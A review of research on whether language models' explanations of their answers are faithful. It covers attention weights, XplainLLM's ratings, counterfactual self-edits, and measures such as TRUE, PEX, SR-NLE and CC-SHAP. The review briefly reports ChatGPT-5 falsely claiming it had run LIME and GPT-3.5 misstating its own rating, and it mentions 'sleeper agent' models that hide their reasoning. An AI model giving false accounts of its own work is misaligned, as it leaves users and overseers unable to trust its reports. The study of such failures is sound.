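Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the experiment with alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. The film reviews in this dataset average 179 words, and the network reduces each review to a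 single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention is meant to provide "an explanation; not the explanation", so an alternative explanation does not refute it.

They proposed first checking whether a model needs its attention weights at all. When they forced a network to weight every word equally, its score for sorting news articles by topic fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, where 1 is perfect, so attention cannot explain much in that case. For detecting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

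They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that could not use a word's context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. The learned weights had therefore captured something about which words mattered. On a similar task about anemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the learned ones.

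The dispute over attention as an explanation has continued. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides rely mainly on experiments, and takes a mathematical approach instead. It also cites a 2022 argument that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong. They isolate the part of attention that affects the output, "efficient attention", and report that it has a causal role in predictions. Their result supports using attention after this part has been isolated, a step XplainLLM does not include.

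Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights check would be easy to run for XplainLLM. The closest result is in the LMExplainer paper, where removing the whole "interpreting component" lowered RoBERTa-large's test score from 77.31% to 71.96%. That suggests the component is useful, but a version with equal weights might have kept most of the gain.

Attention in a graph poses another difficulty. Each weight belongs to a link between two concepts, and the weights add up to 1 separately for each concept that receives information. Under the formula for αᵢⱼ, if a concept has only one neighbour, that neighbour gets a weight of 1, however irrelevant it is. Chen and colleagues do not specify how they turn the weights on links into a ranking of concepts, so the most attended concept may not be the one that contributed most to the answer.

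### What the raters could judge

Chen and colleagues had three experts in language processing and 50 lay people rate 20 randomly selected explanations. The raters marked seven statements as "disagree", "neutral" or "agree", and the researchers converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1. For overall quality, the experts gave an average of 0.91 and the lay people 0.85.

The LMExplainer paper reports the same 28 scores from experts, lay raters, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but all its explanations are of RoBERTa-large. Unless two separate studies produced identical results, nobody in this evaluation rated an explanation of Llama-3-8B.

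One statement was that the explanation of how the AI model works is accurate. Agreeing meant believing that the explanation correctly reflected the model's decision-making, but raters had only the question, the options, the model's answer and the explanation. They could judge whether the explanation made sense, but not whether it was faithful. Chen and colleagues define this rating partly as agreement with the rater's "knowledge or expectations".

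The lay ratings fit this interpretation. Average understandability fell from 0.91 when the model was right to 0.74 when it was wrong, and average rated accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.64. But a faithful explanation is accurate even when the answer is wrong. Although GPT may have described the model less accurately in those cases, the raters couldn't have detected that. They probably gave lower ratings because they disagreed with the answer or found the reasons for it strained.

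Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.71 between trust and understandability, and suggest that clearer explanations increase trust. The questionnaire may have produced some of this correlation, because participants were instructed to disagree with both the statement about trust and the statement about understanding if the explanation was unclear or used overly complex terms.

The automatic raters were no stricter. When a model predicted that carelessly setting a cup on a table might cause "spillage", the top concepts included "cold day" and "written document". GPT-4 wrote that the concepts had no clear relation to the question, but agreed with all seven statements, including the one about accuracy. GPT-3.5 did the same, then incorrectly wrote that it had given a neutral rating for completeness.

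### The debugger-score

Chen and colleagues developed the debugger-score to measure faithfulness more directly. They prompt GPT-4-turbo to act as an expert on the inner workings of language models and rate an explanation from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and accuracy. GPT-4-turbo receives the question, the options, the model's answer, the top concepts and the explanation, but not the model's internal activity or its answers to altered questions, so it has little more information than the human raters.

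The prompt in the LMExplainer paper even equates a score of 1 with a model that is always wrong and a score of 5 with one that is always right. Chen and colleagues report that a cutoff of 3 separated correct predictions from incorrect ones every time, for both faithfulness and accuracy. They present this as evidence that users can rely on the score to decide when to trust a prediction. The score may be useful for that, but explanations of wrong answers should not all score low on a measure of faithfulness.

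The two examples above show the same pattern. GPT-4-turbo gave the "clean room" explanation 1 out of 5 for faithfulness. Its stated reason was that the explanation attributed abstract thought to a model that works by statistical patterns. The "unfeeling" explanation, in which the model supposedly links "sneerer" to John's lack of emotion, got 4. One difference is that "unfeeling" was the right answer. The gap was smaller in the later XplainLLM evaluation, where average faithfulness scores were equivalent to 3.7 for correct predictions and 3.3 for incorrect ones.

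Chen and colleagues mainly used the debugger-score to test whether XplainLLM's explanations help other models explain their own answers. They selected 20 questions likely to make models state false information. Each model explained its answers with and without examples from XplainLLM in its prompt. The table shows the average faithfulness score.

| | Without XplainLLM | With XplainLLM |
|---|---|---|
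| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.67 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.60 | 3.95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.70 | 3.75 |

Llama-3-8B's score fell by a total of three points across only 20 questions, so a few different ratings could reverse the fall. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble using many examples. When they reduced the number of examples from five to two, Llama-3-8B's score rose to the equivalent of 3.55, slightly above its score without examples.

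The rise for GPT-4-turbo is larger, but its answers also improved the most with XplainLLM. If the score depends partly on whether answers are correct, it would have risen even if the explanations were no more faithful. GPT-4-turbo also scored its own explanations, and the program had used earlier debugger-scores to choose the examples.

Chen and colleagues took the 20 questions from XplainLLM itself and do not report removing them from the collection the program drew its examples from. If they left them in, the closest match to each question would have been the same question, with an explanation of another model's answer attached.

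### Borrowed explanations for closed models

Researchers can't attach a graph network to a model such as GPT-4 without access to its internal representations. For these models, the program searches XplainLLM for questions similar to the new one by comparing numerical representations of the texts. It adds the highest-scoring explanation for each match to the prompt as an example, then the model answers the new question and explains its answer. The examples describe RoBERTa-large or Llama-3-8B, each combined with a graph network, so they contain no information about how GPT-4 reaches its answers.

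One question was where you buy tickets at a ticket booth for games. Without the examples, GPT-4-turbo chose "amusement park" and wrote that such parks typically have games and attractions that require tickets. With them, it chose the correct answer, "fairgrounds", and listed "reasoning elements" such as "entertainment_venues", "ticket_purchases" and "game_access" as support for its decision.

Chen and colleagues present this as an example of a more faithful explanation, but no graph network had run on GPT-4-turbo, so nobody had measured these elements. GPT-4-turbo apparently copied the format of the examples, including the underscores, and made up a list to fit its answer. The examples may well have helped it find the right answer, but the explanation does not mention them.

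## Asking a model what would have changed its answer

Researchers can check a counterfactual self-explanation against the model's behaviour, which XplainLLM's raters had no way to do with the explanations they rated. The model answers a question, then edits the input in a way that should change its answer. Researchers give the edited input back to the model and see whether the answer changes. KACE also used edited inputs, but a separate program found them by searching WordNet, whereas here the model that gave the answer proposes the edit.

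Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, illustrate this with a résumé. Llama-2 70B answered "no" when asked whether the candidate was a good fit for a senior software job. They then asked the model to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would answer "yes", and it replaced "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". In a new session, the model read the edited résumé and answered "yes".

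The second answer has to come from a new session. In the old one, the request for a "yes" would still be in the model's context, and the model might answer "yes" whatever the résumé contained.

### Validity and minimality

An edit is valid if it changes the model's answer as intended. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and y′ is the answer that the edited input x′ should produce, the edit is valid when

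f(x′) = y′

Researchers usually report the percentage of edits that meet this condition. Madsen and colleagues and some later researchers call such edits faithful. "Valid" is safer, because an edit can change the answer without showing why the model gave its original one.

An edit is minimal if no smaller edit would have worked. The minimal edit is

x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the size of the change. Replacing the whole résumé with that of an experienced engineer would probably also produce a "yes", but it would not show which part of the original mattered. In ordinary text, finding the smallest edit that works would mean testing an unmanageable number of alternatives. Most studies therefore measure only how much of the text the model changed.

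The first results varied by task. Madsen and colleagues tested models from three families on four datasets. Llama-2 70B could produce valid edits of film reviews, but not of the material in the other three. The researchers concluded that self-explanations should not be trusted in general.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*. The models they tested also did well on film reviews. One review raised hopes that the film would be fun, then added, "Alas, these are only hints." Llama-3 8B changed this to "And indeed, these are more than just hints." About 95% of the edits by Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B were valid, compared with only 39% of those by the smaller Gemma 2B.

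The same three models did much worse when the task was to classify food recalls by type of hazard, with 11% to 41% of their edits valid. They often found the right word but replaced it badly. Llama would change "salmonella" to "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard, and the Gemma models sometimes just put asterisks around the word. The prompt had not specified which of the six hazard types to aim for, and Randl and colleagues think that specifying one would help. They recommend counterfactual self-explanations as an alternative to older methods of explaining models, provided someone checks each edit.

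### When a model disagrees with its own edit

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran the test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using six datasets and specifying the new answer each time.

One of the problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ken puts jelly beans in a box until it weighs 2 pounds, then adds enough brownies to triple the weight. He adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the weight. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, because 3 × 3 + 2 = 11, and twice 11 is 22. When given its revised problem, the model answered 26.

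A first weight of 3.5 pounds would have given 25, so the model changed the right number but to the wrong value. It then made a different mistake when it solved the altered problem.

The table shows the percentage of edits that produced the intended answer in a new session. Gemma 9B produced few usable edits for the hypothetical decisions and the mathematics problems, and almost none for income.

| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
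|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical decisions, such as loans | 33 | 90 | 86 | 84 | 37 | 84 | 84 |
| Whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 | 6 | 67 | 68 | 53 | 0 | 100 | 34 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65 | 88 | 82 | 82 | 86 | 75 | 77 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42 | 94 | 84 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 13 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Natural language inference | 61 | 87 | 58 | 84 | 91 | 23 | 72 |

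The low scores on GSM8K partly show that models are bad at predicting their own answers, but some of the failures are probably arithmetic errors. To write a problem with the answer 25, a model has to work backwards from 25, and the models also had to answer without writing out any steps. On film reviews, they only need to replace negative words with positive ones.

In the results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger model produced valid edits more often than the smaller one in 12 of the 18 comparisons within a model family, including all six for Llama. This contradicts their statement that smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often.

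They also repeated the test without starting a new session. On GSM8K, this raised Mistral 24B's validity from 0% to 86%, but the model could now see the number it was supposed to reach and may have repeated it. On film reviews, the same change lowered DeepSeek-R1's validity from 92% to 54%. The researchers interpret these shifts as a sign of flawed reasoning, since the earlier conversation should not affect the answer.

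The size of an edit here is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into the new one, as a percentage of the longer text's length. For the hypothetical decisions, the average valid edit ranged from 14% for Mistral 24B to 61% for Llama 8B. This suggests that Llama 8B rewrote far more than it had to, but does not show how small a valid edit could have been.

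### Valid edits that change too much

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found the smallest valid edit by using tasks with a limited number of possible inputs. In one task, a model predicts whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers asked each model about all 1,600 combinations of the allowed values, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They did the same for predicting income from age and education, and heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol.

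They measured the distance between two inputs by taking the difference in each feature as a share of its range and averaging across the features. An edit's excess distance is

ED = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

or how much further it went than the smallest edit that would have worked. Suppose a model rates a man with a blood pressure of 135 as having heart disease, and would change its answer at 125. The model proposes 110. If the dataset's blood pressures span 100 points, the edit covers 25% of the range when 10% would have been enough. Blood pressure is one of four features, so the excess distance is 15% divided by four, or about 0.04.

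The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When they asked only for an edit that would change the answer, all of o3's edits were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a house expensive, o3 chose the largest values available in 46% of cases: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any model would call that house expensive, so we learn little about o3 from the edit.

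When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit and explained how they would measure it, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Only about 40% of o3's edits were now valid, although the valid ones had an excess distance of 0.02 or less. That distance is low partly because the average leaves out failed edits, and a tiny edit works mainly when the original input is already close to the point where the answer changes.

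Across all models and tasks, the share of edits that exactly matched a smallest valid edit rose from 2.9% to 14.9%. No model exceeded 32% on any task.

Edits that are too small are more dangerous than edits that are too large. Turning a modest house into a mansion would change the model's prediction, but the edit is uninformative. If a model wrongly gives a blood pressure of 130 as a value that would have changed its prediction, a doctor or patient could act on that false explanation.

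Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler reasons for these failures. Unstable answers did not explain Llama-3.3 70B's failures on the income task, because 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. The best models could also use the distance measure. When o3 had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one, it was right every time.

The researchers then read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while choosing its edits. The model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input. It often referred instead to the decision boundary of another model that it had no access to. Prompting it to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often wrong. Reasoning texts are uncertain evidence of what a model does internally, but the finding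 of low validity does not depend on them.

These tasks are much simpler than real medical or financial decisions. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do even worse on more complex inputs, because more edits are possible.

### Larger models and rationale prompts

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested the effect of model size in ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence entails another in pairs from e-SNLI.

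Larger models produced valid edits far more often. On film reviews, Llama's validity rose from 4% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 89% for the 70-billion-parameter model, averaged over three kinds of prompt. On e-SNLI, it rose from 20% to 89%. Across both families and tasks, validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Kalyvas and colleagues also used edit distance to measure how much of the original text each edit kept. This is a weaker test than Mayne and colleagues' because it doesn't show whether a smaller edit would have changed the model's answer. An edit can also score high for closeness but fail to change the answer. With one of the prompts, the smallest Llama model's edits of film reviews scored 0.83, where 1 means the text is unchanged, but only 3.5% of them changed its answer.

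The third measure was agreement with people: the share of a model's changes that fell on words annotators had marked as justifying the correct label. This share also rose with model size. On film reviews, it was 30% for the smallest Qwen model and 59% for the largest.

The three prompts differed in what came before the edit. The plain prompt stated the original answer and asked for an edit. With the second prompt, the model made the edit in the same conversation as its original answer. With the rationale prompt, the model first listed the words that had caused its answer and then changed only words from that list. In every case, the model judged the edited text separately.

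The table averages the paper's results over the ten models and two tasks, except in the second column, which covers only the three largest Qwen models. All figures are percentages.

| | Valid edits | Valid edits, three largest Qwen models | Closeness to the original text | Changes on words people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 62 | 90 | 75 | 40 |
| Same conversation | 65 | 91 | 76 | 43 |
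| Rationale prompt | 63 | 84 | 80 | 46 |

The rationale prompt made edits smaller and moved them closer to what people had marked, but it "does not consistently improve faithfulness", by which Kalyvas and colleagues mean how often the edits are valid. It produced valid edits more often than the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but less often than the same-conversation prompt. With the three largest Qwen models, it did worse than both. Kalyvas and colleagues also report that the rationale prompt made edits less faithful, which is true of the last two comparisons but fits the overall results less well than their more cautious statement.

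For the large Qwen models, the rationale prompt made the explanations look better but less accurate about the models' behaviour. A person comparing the edits by eye would probably prefer smaller ones that change the expected words, so human ratings could favour the prompt whose edits more often failed when tested on the same model.

Asking for reasons first had similarly mixed effects in the experiments by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues. It raised Mistral 24B's validity on GSM8K from 0% to more than 70% but lowered Llama 70B's validity on the hypothetical decisions from 90% to 47%.

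### Newer models and a search for the edit

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) covers two more recent models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with Llama-3.1 8B. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. If one record lists a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750, the answer should be no, and changing "D850" to "D750" should change it to yes.

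The models gave an answer, an importance score for each field and a counterfactual edit in a single response. The researchers then applied the edit and asked the model again. On average across ten datasets, 63% to 81% of the edits to whole fields were valid, depending on the model and prompt. Claude's edits were valid more often than those of the other two models.

The two kinds of explanation in a response were often inconsistent. In all but one combination of model and prompt, fewer than 40% of the fields the edit changed were among those the model had scored as most important. A low importance score is hard to justify for a field if changing it is enough to reverse the answer.

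Teofili and colleagues compared these edits with ones found by search programs. One program, CERTA, copies values from a third record into one of the originals and keeps asking the model until its answer changes. Its edits were always valid because it tests each one before accepting it, whereas a model explaining itself has to predict an edit's effect without testing it. Search needs many more calls to the model, so the researchers also built a hybrid, ELLMER, which searches only the fields that the model's own explanations rank highest. Combined with CERTA, it too produced only valid edits, with far fewer calls to the model.

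The researchers also asked the models how they had produced their explanations. ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME, a method that estimates the importance of each part of an input by testing many altered versions. It had not, and in some replies it described its scores as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Neither description shows how the model produced its edits.

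ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in these studies. Teofili and colleagues did not measure the size of the edits, so their results do not show whether newer models have overcome the trade-off between validity and minimality that Mayne and colleagues found.

### What a valid edit leaves open

The main advantage of this test over human ratings is that the result depends on the model's own behaviour. An edit passes if it changes the model's answer and fails if it doesn't, regardless of how convincing it sounds. The test also works on closed models, because it needs only their answers.

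The test can also be informative when the original answer is wrong. In a sample exchange that Kalyvas and colleagues print with their prompts, a model wrongly judges that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a field. The animal need not be a dog. The model then changes "animal" to "cat", and its answer becomes no. The edit suggests that the model had said yes because the animal could be a dog, which is not enough for entailment.

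But a valid edit shows only that one change is enough to alter the answer. Suppose the candidate in the résumé example also belonged to a women's chess club, and that deleting "women's" would also have turned the "no" into a "yes". The edit from biology to computer science would still be valid, but it would not reveal the bias. Madsen and colleagues mention that Amazon found this kind of bias in a hiring system in 2018. To find it, someone would have to think of testing the word "women's".

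A valid edit also doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could pass by imitating people both when it judges the text and when it edits it. Changing "dull" to "engaging" in a film review will change nearly every model's answer, so the edit could come from general knowledge of film reviews. Testing one model's edits on other models would help to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, because an edit that changes only the answer of the model that wrote it is better evidence of self-knowledge than one that changes every model's answer. The smallest edits on the house-price task come close to such a test, because they depend on each model's own price threshold, and the models did badly on them.

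Mayne and colleagues suggest that models fail because nothing in ordinary training rewards them for predicting their own answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to make such predictions. Each model received one of its own responses and a proposed edit to the prompt, and had to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. The correct answers came from running the model on the edited prompts. Training improved the models' predictions, including on prompts from a new source and on questions with planted hints. The models learned to judge edits proposed by another system, which is easier than finding a minimal edit themselves.

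A model's behaviour can also change during such training, so the model might learn to describe how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling*, a 2026 paper on this problem, compares a trained model's predictions with both its current behaviour and the behaviour of the original model, which supplied the training answers.

Even a correct prediction would not explain the model's internal process. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, Gemma-3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30. The names clearly affected its answer, but the experiment does not show how. Gemma may have recalled what functions with such names usually do and never worked through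 the code, or it may have begun to work through the code and let the names override the result. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not about a model's internal computation.

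## Newer methods that check the explanation itself

STaR's answer filter keeps any rationale followed by a correct answer, whatever it contains. Five methods from 2025 and 2026 also check the explanation itself, but not all for the same thing.

In the earlier problem about Ken's box of jelly beans, brownies and gummy worms, a model might answer 16 pounds and give these steps as its explanation: three times 2 is 6, adding 2 makes 8, and doubling that makes 16. The explanation is correct, because following the steps gives the right weight, and it is consistent with the answer, because the steps end in 16. But neither property shows that the steps influenced the answer. The model may have memorized "16" from its training data, in which case it would have given the same answer after different steps or none at all.

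An explanation can have any of these properties without the others. If the model writes the right steps and then answers 18, its explanation is correct but inconsistent with the answer. If it adds incorrectly and reports the wrong total, its explanation is incorrect but may well have caused the answer.

### Steps that another program can follow

To test whether an explanation is correct, Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, gives it to a separate program. A language model solves a problem and writes out its method as a list of operations, without stating any intermediate result or the final answer. An executor, V, receives only this list, E, and tries to produce the answer:

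ŷ = V(E)

The explanation counts as trustworthy if the executor's answer, ŷ, matches the known correct answer. The executor uses GPT-4o-mini to interpret the steps and conventional programs to do the arithmetic and apply rules. It doesn't receive the problem, and the steps can't state the answer, so the explanation is less able to leak the answer than in CAGE, where BERT received the question and GPT's explanation could name an option.

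Yang used 200 questions from each of six benchmarks and mainly measured the share of a model's correct answers that the executor could also reach from the steps. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, this share was 97.8% for GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K and 96.1% on competition mathematics, but only 42.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

The prompt can also greatly affect how many of the correct answers the executor can reproduce. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, GPT-4o-mini answered 71.5% of the questions correctly with the ordinary prompt and 70.0% with a prompt to make a plan first. The executor could reproduce 95.8% of the correct answers given with the ordinary prompt, but only 45.7% of those given with the planning prompt. Yang calls the correct answers that the executor could not reproduce "hidden failures" and treats their frequency as a measure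 of unfaithful reasoning.

Some of these failures may occur only because the write-up is incomplete. A plan to find the relevant rule and apply it could accurately outline what the model did without giving the executor the rule. Yang attributes the low HotpotQA figure to a similar problem, since the steps alone cannot supply the outside facts.

Passing the test does not make an explanation faithful either. GPT-4.1-nano answered 65 of the 200 BBH questions incorrectly, and for 16 of those (24.6%), the executor reached the right answer by following the model's steps. By Yang's definition, those 16 explanations are trustworthy, although they lead to a different answer from the one the model gave. GPT-4.1-nano may have made a mistake while carrying out its own steps, or it may have reached its answer in some other way.

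The test cannot detect the same gap when the model's answer is right. If a model remembered "16" and then wrote a valid method for Ken's problem, the executor would get 16 and the explanation would pass. Passing shows that the solution works, which is useful to someone who wants to check or reuse it, but the model may not have used that solution. An explanation that faithfully reports a mistake always fails. If a model added 3 pounds where the problem called for 2, and its steps included that error, the executor would get the wrong weight.

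### Whether the explanation favours the answer

Zhao and Daumé argue in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (2025) that an explanation cannot be faithful if it supports an answer and its opposite equally well. In one of their examples, GPT-4 explained why a hotel review was genuine and, separately, why the same review was fake. Both times, the reason it gave was that the review used a lot of positive language. KACE's sentence about clay had a similar fault, since it gave no reason to reject "neutral".

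Their measure, PEX (prediction-explanation consistency), adapts an older idea called the weight of evidence. For an explanation e of answer a to question q, it is

C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a) ]

Here M(e | q, a) is the probability that the model writes e when asked to explain a, and ¬a is the opposite answer. The score is positive if the explanation is more likely for a than for ¬a. Probabilities of long texts are unreliable and depend on length, so the researchers used Bayes' rule to get a version that needs only the probabilities of the two answers:

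C′(e) = log [ p′ / (1 − p′) ] − log [ p / (1 − p) ]

Here p is the probability the model gives to a before reading the explanation, and p′ is the probability afterwards. There are only two answers, so each fraction is the odds of a against its opposite. Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 80%, and the explanation raises this to 90%. The odds rise from 4 to 9, so the score is 0.81 using natural logarithms. If the probability falls to 60% instead, the score is −0.98, even though the model still favours "genuine".

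Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned three open models to detect fake reviews on TripAdvisor and Amazon, then had them explain their answers. The explanations scored below zero in 61.7% of cases for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral. The abstract reports more than 62%, which slightly overstates the Yi-1.5 result.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Mistral's average score on TripAdvisor was −5.6, which means that adding its own explanation typically divided the odds of its answer by about 270. Ordinary remarks about a hotel review should not have so large an effect. The models were fine-tuned to answer directly after a review, but the score depends on answers given after a review and an explanation. This unfamiliar format may account for part of the drop, and replacing the explanation with a neutral passage would show how much.

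The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé tried three versions and judged the scores "relatively robust", but for Mistral, the rank correlation between two of the versions was only 0.21 to 0.33. This means the two versions put about 60 to 67 of every 100 pairs of explanations in the same order, compared with 50 by chance.

The researchers then trained the models to write more consistent explanations. They sampled 80 explanations for each review, ranked them by score, and used direct preference optimization to train each model to favour its highest-scoring explanations over its lowest-scoring ones.

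To test whether this also made the explanations more faithful, they trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's answers and explanations. The student then predicted the original model's answers for other reviews without seeing explanations. The table shows the average PEX scores and the students' F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 100 being perfect.

| | PEX before training | PEX after training | Student without explanations | Student with explanations from before training | Student with explanations from after training |
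|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor, Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| TripAdvisor, Llama-2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| TripAdvisor, Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Amazon, Mistral | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Amazon, Llama-2 | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Amazon, Yi-1.5 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Every PEX score rose, although three of the six averages remained below zero. Zhao and Daumé report improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%, but percentages make little sense on a scale that has both negative and positive values. Yi-1.5's rise of 3.8 points on TripAdvisor counts as 292.3%, while Llama-2's larger rise of 6.6 points counts as 169%.

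The students also did better in every case, by 1.5 to 9.7 points, so the new explanations contained something useful. It may have been general knowledge about fake reviews. The original models scored about 94 on this task, so a student that became good at spotting fakes would agree with them most of the time. Having the students predict a different model's answers, as Hong and Roth did with their predictor, would help to show whether the explanations taught them about the original models or only about fake reviews.

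PEX also doesn't correct for leakage. An explanation that names the answer should make that answer more probable and so raise its score. In one example, Mistral's explanation before training lists two reasons and scores −2.7. The explanation after training begins with "The review is truthful for the following reasons" and scores 2.0. That opening may have raised the score by itself, though Zhao and Daumé attribute the improvement to better reasons, since the earlier explanation relied on a mention of another hotel, which the model often associates with fake reviews.

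### Explanations that the model corrects

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) introduced SR-NLE, a method in which a model checks its own explanation. The model answers a question and explains its answer in about two sentences. It then criticizes and rewrites the explanation up to three times, while the answer stays the same.

In one version, the model is prompted to assess, in ordinary language, whether the explanation accurately reflects its actual reasoning. In the other, the model is given the five input words that supposedly mattered most to its answer and told to add any that are missing from the explanation. These words come from the model's own ranking, from its attention weights, or from integrated gradients, a method that estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

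For the evaluation, GPT-4o inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the questions. Suppose that adding "greasy" before "hamburger" changes a model's answer from "have fun" to "indigestion". The word made a difference, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it. A program searches the explanation for "greasy" and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the word is missing. The unfaithfulness rate is

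unfaithfulness = N(missing) / N(changed)

where N(changed) is the number of insertions that changed the answer and N(missing) is how many of those the explanation left out.

Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, the average rate was 54.81% for the first explanation. Criticism in ordinary language lowered it to 47.58%. The word lists lowered it more, to 37.23% with the model's own ranking, 36.30% with integrated gradients and 36.02% with attention. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

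The word lists have an advantage on this test that has little to do with faithfulness. The model is prompted to include particular words, and the test checks whether a particular word appears. If "greasy" is on the list, almost any rewrite that follows the prompt will pass. A sentence claiming that people who share a greasy hamburger talk while they eat, and that talking causes indigestion, would count as faithful even though it does not blame the grease. A copy of the whole question would score 0%, the best possible score. The explanations got longer with each round, but length alone does not account for the results, because criticism in ordinary language produced much longer explanations with a smaller improvement.

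Wang and Atanasova take the success of the model's own rankings as a sign that models can identify what mattered to their answers. But a random adjective may also stand out in an ordinary sentence, and a different model might pick it just as often. The model could then be ranking words by how unusual or relevant they are in general, without any self-knowledge.

The answer never changes, so SR-NLE can at best produce a more accurate explanation of it. The test checks only whether the explanation mentions an influential word, which is one aspect of accuracy.

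### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the inserted-word test in 2023. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that this test and others like it do not measure faithfulness. The tests change the input or the reasoning text and compare the model's outputs without examining the process inside the model, so at best they show whether the outputs are consistent with one another.

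They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might use one set of internal pathways to choose an answer and another to write the explanation, yet the answer and explanation could still agree. The extreme case they give is a "sleeper agent", a model whose consistent behaviour hides something else.

They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests often gave different results for the same model and data. This would be hard to explain if all the tests measured faithfulness, but it is less surprising if each test measures its own kind of consistency.

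Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that goes a little further into the model. CC-SHAP compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It uses the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a token over all combinations of the other tokens:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ val(S ∪ {j}) − val(S) ]

N is the number of tokens, S is a set of tokens that does not include j, and val(S) is the probability of the output when the input contains only the tokens in S. Suppose the input has two tokens, "greasy" and "friends". The probability of "indigestion" is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with "greasy" alone, 0.1 with "friends" alone and 0.4 with both. Adding "greasy" raises the probability by 0.4 if "friends" is absent and by 0.3 if it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The value for "friends" is −0.05.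 If the explanation depended mostly on "friends", CC-SHAP would show low consistency.

Even this does not reveal how the model used the words. Parcalabescu and Frank claim only that CC-SHAP is a small step toward measuring faithfulness.

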